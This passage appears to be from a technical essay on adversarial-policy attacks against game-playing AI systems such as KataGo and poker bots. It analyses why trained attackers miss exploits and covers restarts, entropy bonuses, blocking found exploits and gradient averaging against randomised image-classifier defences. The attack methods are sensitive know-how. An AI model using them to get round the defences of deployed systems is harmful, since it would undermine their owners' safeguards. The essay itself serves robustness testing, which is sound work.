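| 50% | 97% | Over 99.9% | 5 |
| 20% | 67% | 99% | 14 |
| 3% | 14% | 46% | 99 |

A few matching runs don't show that $p$ is small. By the same formula, if five runs all miss the larger exploit, $p$ could still be as high as 45% at the 95% confidence level. For three runs, as in the 2020 chess attack, the limit is 63%.

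In the toy game, an attacker that plays nearly at random for 2,000 games before settling on the opening has a 3% chance of playing the certain win in those games. With 99 such runs, or 198,000 games in total, there is a 95% chance that at least one attacker plays it. A single settled attacker would have only an 11% chance over the same number of games, because it rarely tries other first moves. But an attacker that plays the winning sequence once usually doesn't learn it, so the true $p$ is well below 3%.

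Runs also share their settings, and if those settings lead every run to the same exploit, $p$ is close to zero. The compute used for the cyclic attack was enough to repeat the pass attack 109 times. Random play already beat the first victim in the pass attack's curriculum, so all 109 runs would probably have found the passing trick.

Gleave and colleagues trained five attackers against each victim for 20 million steps and reported the best. Their graphs show the median run and the range from worst to best, but the text gives no figures for the spread. Even the best run could miss a stronger strategy. In *Sumo Humans*, where the first player to fall loses, the attackers learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. This worked well against one victim, which fell over in 88% of games. Against the other two, the best attackers won 62% and 45% of games, less than the strongest self-play opponent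 had won against the same victims. $V^*$ is at least as high as that opponent's win rate, so all five runs against each of these two victims fell short of it.

The shortfall has several possible causes. Gleave and colleagues stopped training the attackers at 20 million steps because further training brought diminishing returns, which suggests that the attackers had settled. But the opponents from self-play had trained for 34 to 68 times as long, with extra rewards at the start, so the attackers might have kept improving very slowly with more training. The opponents' networks also had memory, and if the attackers' networks had none, part of the shortfall is a representation gap.

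Attacks on four-legged robots in a similar game did poorly, and the paper concludes that victims are easier to attack when the attacker controls more of what they observe. That may be true, but the team tuned its training settings on two games with humanoid robots, so the low win rates might partly reflect settings that suited the four-legged robots less well.

Differences between runs may also affect the comparison in *You Shall Not Pass* between the older attack and the one with a policy-coverage bonus. Zheng and colleagues report 59.64% for the older attack and 83.91% for their own, but Gleave and colleagues reported 86% for the older attack. The victims, implementations or settings may have differed. Picking the best of five runs could also explain part of the gap. If so, the bonus mainly made a strong attack easier to find, and a tester could have got a similar result by running the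 older attack more times.

### When to give up on a run

Restarting works best when a run either finds the exploit early or gets stuck for a very long time. In *Optimal Speedup of Las Vegas Algorithms* (1993), Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman worked out when to restart a randomised search. Let $T$ be the random time that one run needs to succeed. If the searcher abandons every run that hasn't succeeded by a cutoff $c$, the expected total time is

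$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[\min(T, c)]}{P(T \le c)}.$$

The numerator is the average time spent on a run, and the denominator is the chance that it succeeds. Suppose 20% of runs find the larger exploit after 10 GPU-days and the rest need 1,000. Without restarts, the average wait is $0.2 \times 10 + 0.8 \times 1{,}000 = 802$ GPU-days. Restarting after 10 GPU-days reduces it to $10/0.2 = 50$. Doubling the cutoff to 20 raises the average to only 90, but with a cutoff of 9, no run ever finds the larger exploit.

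The best cutoff depends on the distribution of $T$, which a tester rarely knows. For that case, Luby and colleagues propose runs of length

$$1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 8, \dots$$

in some convenient unit of time. The pattern divides the total time about equally between the different run lengths. Its expected time exceeds that of the best cutoff by at most a factor that grows with the logarithm of the best time, and no other schedule that ignores the distribution can do better by more than a constant factor.

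The theory assumes that the searcher recognises success. An attacker's 30% win rate doesn't show whether a better exploit exists, so the tester has to set a target win rate. If that target were unreachable, the restarts would never end.

Restarts also waste effort when a run makes steady progress towards its goal, as the cyclic-adversary did. Its win rate against the defended KataGo at 4,096 visits rose as follows:

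| GPU-days of training | Share of KataGo's own training | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 750 | 4.7% | 64.6% |
| 1,206 | 7.6% | 94% |
| 2,223 | 14% | 95.7% |

With 2,223 GPU-days, a tester could have run three attacks of about 740 days each. If all three had followed this curve, the best would have won about 65% of its games, about 30 percentage points less than the single long run. Stopping after 1,206 days would have lowered the win rate by less than two points by this measure and left almost enough compute for a second run of the same length, which might have found a new exploit. However, the table understates the benefit of the last thousand GPU-days, because during that time the attacker trained against victims with much more search.

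Stopping earlier would have been even worse. At 220 million steps, 40% of the run's total, the attacker won almost none of its games at 4,096 visits. A tester who looked only at that win rate would have seen no reason to continue. But the attacker was already beating the same network without search, and its average losing margin at 4,096 visits shrank gradually before the win rate jumped. Either result would have been a reason to continue.

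### Resetting part of a network

A restart throws away everything the attacker has learned, but other researchers have reset only part of an agent. In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) found that agents can overfit to their earliest experience and then learn poorly from what comes later. They periodically reset the last layers of the network, or the whole network in some agents, to random weights, but kept the agent's stored experience. This improved results on standard reinforcement learning tasks.

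*Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) showed a related problem: networks that learn a long series of tasks gradually become worse at learning anything new. The paper's remedy is to keep replacing a small share of the least-used units with new ones. An attacker that works through a curriculum also faces a series of tasks, so it could in principle lose the ability to learn before it reaches the final victim. The cyclic-adversary apparently didn't, because it was still learning to set longer traps near the end of its run.

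Neither study trained attackers against a frozen game-playing victim, where these resets would probably help less. They help an agent learn from experience it already has, and an attacker that has settled on one exploit usually lacks the experience it needs. In the toy game, 10,000 stored games from the settled attacker have a 0.6% chance of including the certain win, so a new network trained on those games would most likely learn the opening again. AlphaStar's exploiters also returned to their imitation weights after each attack, but they had new games to learn from and a new version of the victim to play against.

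### Rewarding randomness

A tester can also try to stop the attacker from settling by paying it to stay random. An *entropy bonus* adds $\beta H$ to the objective, where $H$ measures how evenly the attacker spreads its play over the possible moves and $\beta$ is the weight of the bonus. If $H$ covers the whole sequence of moves in the toy game, the policy that maximises the sum plays each sequence with probability proportional to

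$$e^{R/\beta},$$

where $R$ is the average result of that sequence. This gives two numbers for each value of $\beta$. One is how often the attacker tries the certain win before it has learned that the line is any good, when it still treats $R$ as zero. The other is how often the ideal policy plays the line once its true value is known.

| Weight $\beta$ | Games per try before discovery | Use of the certain win after discovery |
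|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.7 million | 99.6% |
| 0.08 | 236,000 | 53% |
| 0.10 | 144,000 | 13% |
| 0.15 | 92,000 | 0.8% |

No fixed weight on the bonus lets the attacker both find the line that wins for certain and then use it reliably. At 0.05, the attacker tries the line as rarely as one that has settled on the opening. At 0.15, it tries the line almost as often as an untrained attacker, but it plays so randomly that it would rarely use the line even after finding it. A tester would have to start with a large bonus and reduce it during training. Even then, the bonus can't make the attacker try the line more often than random play would, which is once in 65,536 games.

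The published attacks don't show how much such a bonus would help. Gleave and colleagues tuned its weight along with their other settings and ended up at zero. Zheng and colleagues' coverage bonuses instead reward reaching new situations, so they can push an attacker further from its old strategy than random moves would.

### Blocking compared with other changes

A new seed, new starting weights and an entropy bonus all leave the old exploit in place, so it can attract the attacker again. Blocking removes it. The toy game shows the difference in a batch of 1,000 games that includes one chance play of the certain win. The last column adds up the advantages of all the games that began with the same first move:

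| Attacker | Opening | Games per chance play of the certain win | Total advantage for its first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled on the opening | Works | 1.6 million | −1.9 |
| New random weights | Works | 65,536 | −3.9 |
| Settled on the opening | Blocked | 1.6 million | +0.99 |
| New random weights | Blocked | 65,536 | +0.75 |

While the opening works, a chance win that starts with a different move leaves that move less likely. Once the opening is blocked, the attacker's expected result is close to zero, so losses have almost no effect on what it learns, and the same win makes the move more likely. Blocking the opening lets the attacker learn from lucky wins, and giving it new random weights makes those wins 25 times as frequent, so a tester should do both.

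Blocking an exploit also takes away the easy wins, so the attacker may have almost nothing left to learn from. In the toy game, an attacker searching for the second exploit then has the same problem as one that never wins. The same difficulty arose in the attack on KataGo. After blocking the passing trick, Wang and colleagues started the curriculum from a much weaker network than before, and the new attack needed about 16 times as many training steps as the first.

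Blocking an exploit changes the victim and can create a new weakness, as the seki exploit shows. The tester therefore has to replay every new attacker against the original victim. The cyclic-adversary's exploit worked against the original, but the seki attacker's did not. Retraining the victim can do more damage than adding a hard-coded rule. When Gleave and colleagues retrained their runner only against the attacker, it forgot how to beat normal opponents. When they mixed in normal opponents, the normal blocker's win rate still rose from 48% to 57%.

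The tester can avoid these side effects by leaving the victim unchanged and changing the attacker's reward instead. In Go, the tester could give the attacker no credit for games that KataGo loses by passing early. The attacker would then have to look for another way to beat the same victim. But this works only if the tester can reliably recognise the old exploit in the game record. Early passes are easy to detect, but a rule for ring-shaped captures would need more care because it might miss slight variations.

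Training from different starting weights can produce a different exploit, but not necessarily a more general one, as the seki attack showed. When Wang and colleagues continued training the cyclic-adversary against the repaired KataGo, it kept the ring but moved it from a corner to the middle of one side. Its win rate against the older, unrepaired network fell from 97.3% to 56%. Starting from an old attacker is a good way to test whether a repair covers variations of a known exploit. Blocking that exploit and starting again from random weights makes more sense when looking for a different kind of weakness.

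## Can the attacker's network or its set of moves be too small?

Even with perfect training, an attacker can't do better than $V_{\text{net}}$, the best result that its network and set of moves allow. How far $V_{\text{net}}$ falls below $V^*$ depends on which situations the network can't distinguish, what earlier information it doesn't retain and which moves are missing.

### What merged situations cost

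Suppose the attacker's network in the toy game can't distinguish its third move from its sixth, and the winning sequence needs a different option at each. The network has to use the same probabilities for both moves, so at best it picks each of the two options half the time and gets both moves right in 25% of games. Trying the winning sequence now succeeds less often than the opening that wins 30% of games, so a perfectly trained attacker chooses that opening.

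An attacker with no memory, not even of how many moves it has played, does worse still. If the winning sequence uses each of the four options twice, this attacker can play it no more often than once in 65,536 games, which is no better than random play. If the opening is two different options, the attacker can play them in the right order in at most a quarter of its games, so its best win rate is about 7.5%.

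For situations that never occur in the same game, the loss has a simple form. Let $v(I,a)$ be the attacker's average winnings from move $a$ in situation $I$, multiplied by how often $I$ arises. An attacker that can tell the situations apart picks the best move in each, while one that merges them has to pick a single move for all:

$$\sum_I \max_a v(I,a) \;\ge\; \max_a \sum_I v(I,a).$$

An exact best response earns the left-hand side. *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games* (Johanson, Waugh and colleagues, 2011) calculates one for two-player Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes. The game has $9.17 \times 10^{17}$ states, which would take about ten years to examine at three billion a second. The program instead follows only the cards and bets that both players can see, and at each point works out the best move for each of a player's possible hands at once.

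A small poker example shows how much an attacker loses by forgetting. The victim is equally likely to hold a strong or a weak hand. In each of two rounds, it raises 90% of the time with a strong hand and 30% of the time with a weak one, and otherwise calls. The attacker's hand beats only the weak hand. If the victim raises in the second round, the attacker can fold and earn nothing, or call and risk one chip to win two.

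| Victim's action in the first round | How often this comes before a second-round raise | Attacker's chance of winning | $v(I,\text{call})$ in chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raised | 45% of hands | 10% | −0.315 |
| Called | 15% of hands | 70% | +0.165 |
| Attacker can't remember | 60% of hands | 25% | −0.150 |

An attacker with memory folds in the first case and calls in the second, earning 0.165 chips a hand. An attacker without memory can do no better than always folding, which earns nothing.

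The attackers in *Approximate Exploitability* avoid this loss. The paper assumes that players remember everything they have observed, and its attackers use the victim's policy to calculate the exact probability of each hidden hand. Any remaining representation gap must come from the network or the list of moves.

### Table and network attackers

In the 2020 version of the paper, the comparison of table and network attackers covered Leduc poker and Liar's Dice, a small bluffing game. Some victims moved at random. Others had trained for 100,000 games with A2C, a standard policy-gradient method. The figures are shares of the exact best response's winnings:

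| Game | Victim | Table attacker | Network attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc poker | Random | 99.6% | 85.9% |
| Leduc poker | A2C | not reported | 93.3% |
| Liar's Dice | Random | 97.4% | 94.2% |
| Liar's Dice | A2C | not reported | 96.8% |

A table can express any policy, so the 2.6% that the tabular attacker missed in Liar's Dice must be an optimisation gap. Timbers and colleagues attribute the network's larger shortfall to approximation error, but other details in their paper suggest that training was the cause. The 98% that their later network attacker reached in Leduc poker also suggests this.

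The network had eight layers of 128 units, or over 100,000 weights, for a poker game with fewer than 1,000 situations. When Timbers and colleagues varied the settings, different network architectures gave broadly similar results, while the number of simulations per move had a very large effect. The network attacker also did better against the A2C victims than against the random ones, even though the best response to a random victim should be no harder to express, because a random victim's bets reveal nothing about its cards.

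None of this is conclusive. The tuning changed one setting at a time, so a larger network may have had the same training problem as the smaller one, as in the Liar's Poker attack. Leduc poker allows a direct test because the exact best response is available. A tester could train the network to copy that response and then play the copy against the victim. If the copy won nearly as much as the exact best response, the representation gap would be close to zero.

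### A small network against KataGo

The attackers that beat KataGo had much smaller networks than it did, with fewer blocks of layers and fewer channels (a measure of width).

| | Attacker | Latest victim |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 6 | 40 |
| Channels | 96 | 256 |
| Operations per evaluation | 0.7 billion | 33.4 billion |

Evaluating a position with the attacker's network therefore takes about 1/48 of the computation. A high win rate also limits how large the representation gap can be. No attacker can win more than all its games, and $V_{\text{net}}$ is at least as high as the result that training reached, so

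$$V^* - V_{\text{net}} \le 1 - V(\hat\pi).$$

The cyclic adversary won 97.3% of games against the undefended KataGo at 4,096 visits, so its representation gap there was at most 2.7 percentage points, apart from sampling error. At 10 million visits it won 72%, so the gap could be as large as 28 points, and a bigger network might have done better.

A small network was probably enough because the exploit requires little general skill at Go. A Go expert on Wang and colleagues' team learned the ring trick from the attacker's game records and used it, without a computer's help, to win over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. By contrast, the first direct attacks on AlphaZero used AlphaZero's published settings and still lost most of their games.

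However, the 6-block network won with help from a search of 600 visits per move, which used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. If the search evaluates the two networks about equally often, KataGo's network accounts for 98% of the computation. The attacker may have needed those predictions to win. When it played two other Go programs but still used KataGo's network to predict their moves, it won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. The Go expert beat Leela Zero with the same trick, so Leela Zero does have the weakness.

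These compute requirements also make it practical for a tester to try a larger attacker. Against a victim searching 4,096 visits, an attacker with a 40-block network would need only about a tenth more compute to play each training game. However, updating the network would take about 48 times as much compute per position, and a larger network might need more games to learn from.

### When a short list of moves hides a weakness

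In no-limit Texas hold'em, players can bet any number of their remaining chips, so a single decision can involve thousands of legal moves. Poker programs usually plan with a short list, such as fold, call, bet the size of the pot, or bet everything. An attacker limited to the same list may never make the bet that the victim handles badly.

Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, measured this with an attack that needs no training, called *local best response*. It keeps a probability for each of the 1,326 two-card hands that the victim might hold and updates these after every action the victim takes. It then works out the average result of each move on its list, assuming that nobody bets again afterwards. For a bet of size $a$, this is

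$$U(a) = f m + (1-f)\big[w(m+a) - (1-w)(k+a)\big],$$

where $m$ is the pot, $k$ the cost of calling, $f$ the chance that the victim folds, and $w$ the attacker's chance of winning if it doesn't. The attack picks the move with the highest value and folds if none is above zero. Its average winnings are a lower bound on exploitability, just as a trained attacker's are.

A victim that always calls gives a simple test. With 200 big blinds each, the best response waits until all the cards are out and goes all-in whenever it is more likely than not to win. It does this in half of all hands and wins three-quarters of them, so it earns

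$$\tfrac12\left(\tfrac34 - \tfrac14\right) \times 200 = 50 \text{ big blinds a hand.}$$

Local best response won the following amounts:

| Moves on the list | Rounds in which it could bet | Big blinds won per hand |
|---|---|---|
| Fold, call | None | 0 |
| Fold, call, pot, all-in | All four | 34 |
| Fold, call, pot, all-in | Last two | 49 |

With only fold and call, no attacker can win anything from this victim on average, so the representation gap accounts for the whole 50. The longer list includes every move the best response makes, so the 16 big blinds missing from the second row are due to a failure of the search, which found an attacker that goes all-in too early.

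Lisý and Bowling found a less artificial case in a program that distinguished every possible hand but planned with only those four moves. The exact best response limited to the same moves won only 90 thousandths of a big blind (mbb) per hand. Always folding loses 750, so the program looked very hard to exploit. But local best response with 56 bet sizes in the last two rounds won 2,403, so even a perfect attacker limited to the four moves missed at least 2,313 mbb per hand of weakness.

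The program's strategy didn't cover other bet sizes, so it treated each one as the most similar size it did cover. The attacker could exploit this without all 56 sizes. It still won 1,849 mbb when its only moves were fold, call, the smallest legal bet, all-in, and bets of two, four and eight times the pot. If a tester gives the attacker only the victim's own list of moves, the test covers only situations the victim was prepared for.

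### When a short list scores higher

If every move on list $A$ is also on list $B$, an attacker with list $B$ can play any policy that uses only $A$. Against the same frozen victim, then,

$$\max_{\pi \in \Pi_A} V(\pi) \le \max_{\pi \in \Pi_B} V(\pi),$$

where $\Pi_A$ and $\Pi_B$ are the sets of policies that the two lists allow. If the attacker with the shorter list nevertheless scores higher by more than chance, the other attacker has missed a policy that was available to it, and its search or training has failed.

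This happened in attacks on Slumbot, a program that came second in the 2016 Annual Computer Poker Competition. The learned attacker comes from the 2022 version of *Approximate Exploitability*:

| Attack | Victim | Bets allowed | Rounds with betting | Won, mbb per hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local best response | Original | 56 sizes | All four | 763 |
| Local best response | Original | 56 sizes | Last two | 3,763 |
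| Local best response | Original | Pot, all-in | Last two | 4,020 |
| Learned attacker | Reconstruction | Pot, all-in | All four | 1,259 |

The first two attacks are the clearest evidence because they faced the same victim. Local best response did 3,000 mbb a hand worse when it was free to bet early. Lisý and Bowling explain that the method is greedy, so it bets heavily before it has learned much about the victim's hand, or makes the victim fold while the pot is still small. Limiting it to checking or calling in the first two rounds corrected this fault in the search. The third result doesn't reveal a failure in the same way, because neither list of bet sizes contains all of the other. The 56 sizes include bets of about 0.94 and 1.08 times the pot, but not a bet of exactly the pot.

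The learned attacker could use, in every round, the same types of bet as the attack that won 4,020 mbb. It could therefore have played that attack's strategy of checking or calling until the third round. Against the original Slumbot, its optimisation gap would have been at least $4{,}020 - 1{,}259 = 2{,}761$ mbb. But Timbers and colleagues attacked a reconstruction, which may have been harder to exploit than the original. Slumbot's author, Eric Jackson, supplied data files from 2016, and they ran these with newer code and a configuration that he believed was the closest match.

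The reconstruction would have to be much harder to exploit to explain the whole difference. Act1 finished third in the competition and was the least exploitable of the competition programs that Lisý and Bowling tested, but it still lost 2,597 mbb to local best response with pot and all-in bets in the last two rounds. The learned attacker probably missed most of Slumbot's weakness, but we can't tell from the comparison how much it missed. Running local best response against the reconstruction would settle the question.

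The learned attacker could learn to wait. Against the victim that always calls, it won 49.7 of a possible 50 big blinds with no limit on early betting. Slumbot was harder to learn against, and the freedom to bet early may have made good strategies harder to find.

The rule that more moves can't hurt applies only to the best response against a fixed victim. Programs like Slumbot are built by solving a simplified version of poker for both players at once, and making that version more detailed can make the resulting program more exploitable. Johanson and colleagues cite an earlier study that found this in a toy poker game.

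Shortening the list of moves makes the search easier, but a tester has to know which moves to leave out. Suppose a tester removes one of the four options from the toy game at random. An average winning sequence survives with probability $(3/4)^8$, or about 10%. If it does, random play finds it once in $3^8 = 6{,}561$ games instead of once in 65,536. The search is about ten times as fast but can succeed only a tenth of the time, so the tester gains nothing. The restriction on early betting helped in poker because Lisý and Bowling knew that their method bet too soon.

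### Removing choices that the best attack doesn't need

SA-RL, the earlier attack that Zheng and colleagues compared with their exploration bonuses, directly learns how to alter what the victim observes. When the victim plays a video game, SA-RL has to choose a whole altered image at every step, although the victim may have only 18 possible actions. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) introduced PA-AD, an attack that gives the attacker a much smaller set of choices.

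Their starting point is that an altered observation affects the game only through the victim's choice of action. If the attacker replaces the true observation $s$ with $h(s)$, the victim behaves as though it had the policy

$$\pi_h(\cdot \mid s) = \pi(\cdot \mid h(s)).$$

PA-AD therefore divides the attack into two parts. A *director*, trained by reinforcement learning, chooses a direction in which to shift the victim's action probabilities, so it outputs about 18 numbers instead of an image. An *actor*, which uses no reinforcement learning, then searches for the permitted alteration that shifts the probabilities furthest in that direction.

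Suppose a victim has two actions and normally goes left 60% of the time, and the permitted alterations can move this probability anywhere between 30% and 80%. If the victim's behaviour everywhere else stays the same, its average result either rises or falls steadily as the probability of going left increases. The worst result is therefore at 30% or 80%, so the director only has to choose between left and right. Sun and colleagues prove more generally that, among all the policies that permitted alterations can produce, at least one of the worst for the victim lies on the outer boundary, where the shift can't go any further in its direction. PA-AD can therefore ignore smaller shifts without losing the best attack.

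The director also plans ahead. A simpler attack that only stops the victim from taking its best action at each step may miss a chance to lead it into a trap several steps later. Sun and colleagues report that PA-AD outperformed earlier attacks in Atari video games and simulated robot tasks.

The proof shows that the attack's objective has the right optimum, but training may not reach it. The director can still stop at a local exploit. The actor also has to find the largest possible shift, which is a difficult optimisation problem when the victim is a neural network. If it finds only a smaller shift, the director may be unable to produce the best attack. PA-AD also needs full knowledge of the victim's policy, whereas SA-RL can treat the victim as a black box. The proof doesn't justify shortening a list of poker bets either, because the program that planned with four moves was weakest against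 the bets that such a list leaves out.

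## Does randomness in the victim's play hide its weaknesses?

An attacker's win rate is $V^*$ minus whatever it loses by not learning the best strategy. Randomness in the victim's moves can lower that win rate in two ways. It can reduce $V^*$, which makes the victim harder to beat, or it can leave $V^*$ unchanged and make the best strategy harder to learn, which only makes the victim look safer.

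### When randomness protects the victim

In rock-paper-scissors, a victim that always plays rock loses every game to paper. If a draw counts as half a win, every attacker averages one half, the value of the game, against a victim that plays each option a third of the time. This victim's exploitability is zero, so training cannot help an attacker do better. The drawback, noted in a footnote in *Approximate Exploitability*, is that uniform play only ties on average with an opponent who always plays rock.

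Randomness can protect a victim in longer games too. Suppose the victim picks one of several fixed policies before each game, policy $i$ with probability $p_i$, and let $V_i(\pi)$ be the attacker's average result against that policy. Then

$$\max_\pi \sum_i p_i V_i(\pi) \;\le\; \sum_i p_i \max_\pi V_i(\pi).$$

An attacker must use one policy against a whole mixture of victim policies, but could use a different one against each victim policy separately. A mixture is therefore never more exploitable than its policies are on average. It can still be more exploitable than the least exploitable of them, for example if a strong chess program sometimes plays a random move.

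Suppose the eight-move sequence in the toy game now works only if the victim makes four errors, each with the same probability. The opening still wins 30% of the time.

| Chance of each error | Eight-move sequence wins | $V^*$ | Random games per win with the sequence | Shortfall of an attacker that settles on the opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 65,536 | 70 points |
| 90% | 65.6% | 65.6% | 100,000 | 35.6 points |
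| 75% | 31.6% | 31.6% | 207,000 | 1.6 points |
| 50% | 6.25% | 30% | 1.05 million | None |

When the victim makes each error with 50% probability, the sequence wins only about once in a million games of random exploration. But the attacker loses nothing by missing it, because the opening is now the best response. When the probability is 90%, the sequence is still by far the best strategy, and random play takes about 50% longer to find it than against a victim that always errs. An attacker that settles on the opening wins 30% of its games in every row, so its win rate alone doesn't show whether randomness has removed the larger weakness.

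### When randomness only hides a weakness

A different kind of randomness leaves $V^*$ at 100%. Suppose the victim answers each of the attacker's first seven moves with one of two replies, chosen at random, and the attacker's correct next move depends on all the replies so far. An attacker that sees the replies and knows the correct move after each sequence of them wins every game.

Random play still wins once in 65,536 games, but each win now provides much less information. The victim's replies can form $2^7 = 128$ sequences, which together contain 255 situations where the attacker must learn the right move. One win shows the right move in eight of them. A random attacker would need about 700 wins, or 46 million games, to win against every sequence of replies.

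How much harder this makes training depends on what the situations have in common. If the right move depends only on the latest reply and the number of moves played, the attacker has just 15 decisions to learn. A network that picks up this pattern can apply what it learns from one win to many other games.

### Noisier results and misplaced credit

Randomness also makes each game less informative. In the original toy game, where the attacker's moves $A$ don't depend on the victim's replies, the variance of the result $R$ splits into two parts:

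$$\operatorname{Var}(R) = \operatorname{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[R \mid A]\big) + \mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(R \mid A)\big].$$

The first part comes from differences between the attacker's own choices, which the attacker needs to learn about. The second comes from the victim's randomness and is zero for a deterministic victim, which always gives the same reply in the same situation.

Against a deterministic victim, the attacker can tell which of two lines of play is better by playing one game with each. If the victim plays randomly and the lines win 30% and 40% of the time, the attacker needs about 180 games with each before the expected difference is twice its standard error. If they win 30% and 31% of the time, it needs about 17,000 games with each.

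The noise also affects *credit assignment*, the problem of working out which moves led to a result. In the toy game, the six moves after the opening make no difference. But when the attacker's expected win rate is 30%, a win gives each of those moves an advantage of $+0.7$ and a loss gives each $-0.3$. These advantages average to zero over many games, but in any one batch they push the policy in arbitrary directions. If the opening always won, the expected result would be 1, every advantage would be zero, and the irrelevant moves would cause no noise.

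A value network only partly solves this problem. Suppose an attacker has learned the eight-move sequence against the victim that makes each of its four errors with probability one half. Just before the last error, the attacker's chance of winning is one half. The attacker plays the correct move, and the victim's reply changes that chance to 1 or 0. The move gets an advantage of $+0.5$ or $-0.5$, although it was correct in either case.

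An attacker that knows the victim's reply probabilities can avoid this noise. It can judge a move by the average value of the positions that may follow,

$$\sum_{r} P(r \mid s, a)\, V(s'_r),$$

where $r$ runs over the victim's replies and $s'_r$ is the position after each. This average doesn't depend on which reply the victim happens to play.

### Replaying a winning line

If both the game and the victim are deterministic, an attacker that wins once can replay the same moves and win every time. In that case, $V^*$ can only be a loss, a draw or a win.

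A little randomness in the victim's play can stop an attacker from replaying a memorised sequence of moves. If the victim gives its usual reply 99% of the time, a sequence that depends on 100 replies plays out as memorised in 37% of games. At 95%, this falls to 0.6%. The victim may still have the same underlying weakness, but the attacker has to exploit it in positions it hasn't memorised.

Programs that use tree search often choose each move with probability proportional to $n^{1/\tau}$, where $n$ is the number of visits the move received and $\tau$, called the temperature, is a setting that controls how random the choice is. If two moves received 500 and 300 visits, the second has a 37.5% chance at $\tau = 1$ and a 0.6% chance at $\tau = 0.1$.

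The ring exploit against KataGo doesn't depend on a memorised line, because a human expert could use it in many different games.

### When the attacker predicts the wrong replies

An attacker that plans ahead can also fail because it predicts the wrong replies. Suppose one line of play wins if the victim makes a certain error and loses otherwise, while a safer line wins half the time. The victim's network makes the error 90% of the time on its own, but only 10% of the time with search. If the victim plays with search, an attacker that predicts replies from the network alone chooses the first line and wins 10% of its games instead of 50%.

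The attackers that beat KataGo used adversarial Monte Carlo tree search, or A-MCTS. Wang and colleagues describe four ways for it to predict KataGo's replies:

| Variant | Source of the predicted reply | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A-MCTS-S (sample) | A random draw from the victim's network | Lowest |
| A-MCTS-S++ | The same, after averaging the network's output over rotated and reflected boards | Up to 8 times as much for each prediction |
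| A-MCTS-R (recursive) | A new search by a simulated victim | Multiplied by the number of visits in the simulated search |
| A-MCTS-VM (victim model) | A copy of the victim's network, retrained to predict its moves against this attacker | Same as A-MCTS-S during play, plus the retraining |

A-MCTS-S models KataGo almost exactly when KataGo plays without search, but underestimates it when it searches. The pass-adversary, which had trained only against victims without search, won 15.3% of games with A-MCTS-S when KataGo used 8 visits a move. With A-MCTS-R, it won 87.8% against the same victim. The attacker's network was the same in both tests, so better predictions alone added 72.5 percentage points. A tester who had tried only A-MCTS-S, which takes less compute, would have concluded that 8 visits were enough to stop the attack.

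For the cyclic-adversary, prediction errors cost less but still lost some games. It lost 9 of 50 games to KataGo at a million visits a move, and in five of those nine it had reached a position from which it could have forced a win. Wang and colleagues returned to the last such position in each game and let the attacker search again with A-MCTS-R, still using 600 visits of its own:

| Visits in the simulated victim's search | Positions where the attacker found the right move |
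|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 0 of 5 |
| 10 | 2 of 5 |
| 100 | 3 of 5 |
| 1,000 | 3 of 5 |
| 10,000 | 4 of 5 |
| 100,000 | 5 of 5 |

Simulating the victim's full search would take about 600 million visits per attacker move. Simulating it with only 100 visits takes about 60,000 per attacker move, far fewer than the victim's own million, and corrected three of the five mistakes. If all five games had become wins, the attacker's win rate would have risen from 82% to 92%. But the test covered only games the attacker had lost, and a different search might also have lost some of the games the attacker had won.

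Results in full games were similar. An older cyclic-adversary won all its games with A-MCTS-R and did worse with A-MCTS-S++. The final version gained nothing from A-MCTS-R at up to 128 victim visits, because it was already winning almost every game.

These experiments test the effect of wrong predictions rather than randomness, since KataGo with search isn't necessarily more random than KataGo without it. They still show how a victim can look safer than it is. As KataGo searches more, A-MCTS-S predicts its moves less accurately, so the attacker's win rate would fall even if KataGo's understanding of the game stayed the same. Wang and colleagues recognised this problem and ran a test without the attacker. They took ten positions in which KataGo, at 1,600 visits, had missed its last chance to win, and gave it more search. At 500,000 visits it found a winning move in eight of them, so at least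 some of the protection that search provides is real.

The AlphaZero attacks had the same mismatch. The attacker in *Approximate Exploitability* predicted the victim's replies using only the victim's network, although the victim also used search to choose its moves. The Go attack took longer against victims that searched more. The paper attributes this to those victims' greater strength, but worse predictions may also have contributed.

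Later attackers of KataGo also used the victim's network to predict its replies. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) attacked a version of KataGo that had been through nine rounds of attack and retraining. One new attacker won 81% of games against it at 512 visits, but only 13% when the attacker played without search. Turning off the search removed both the attacker's planning and its predictions, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

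### Averaging over the randomness

Researchers who study image classifiers faced the problem of randomised victims earlier. An attacker tries to make the classifier mislabel an image by changing the pixels slightly. To find these changes, the attacker follows the gradient of the classifier's error with respect to the pixels. Some defences add randomness to the image or the network, so the gradient changes each time the attacker computes it.

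Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, attacked such defences by averaging. If $t$ is a random transformation of the image $x$ and $f$ is the classifier's output, then

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_t\big[f(t(x))\big] = \mathbb{E}_t\big[\nabla_x f(t(x))\big],$$

so the average gradient over many random draws points in the right direction even when a single one doesn't. One defence resized and padded each image at random. Its designers' strongest attack had left the classifier with 32.8% accuracy, but that attack used a small fixed set of random patterns and learned to beat only those. By averaging over new draws, Athalye and colleagues reduced the accuracy to 0.0%, counting an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong ten times out of ten. The defence's robustness had been almost entirely apparent.

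An attacker in a game can average its results over more games before each update. Playing $k$ times as many games reduces the variance of the average by a factor of $k$, but this doesn't help an attacker that never wins. Each sample also takes more work than it does when attacking a classifier, because the attacker has to play its way back to the same position, while a classifier can process the same image many times.

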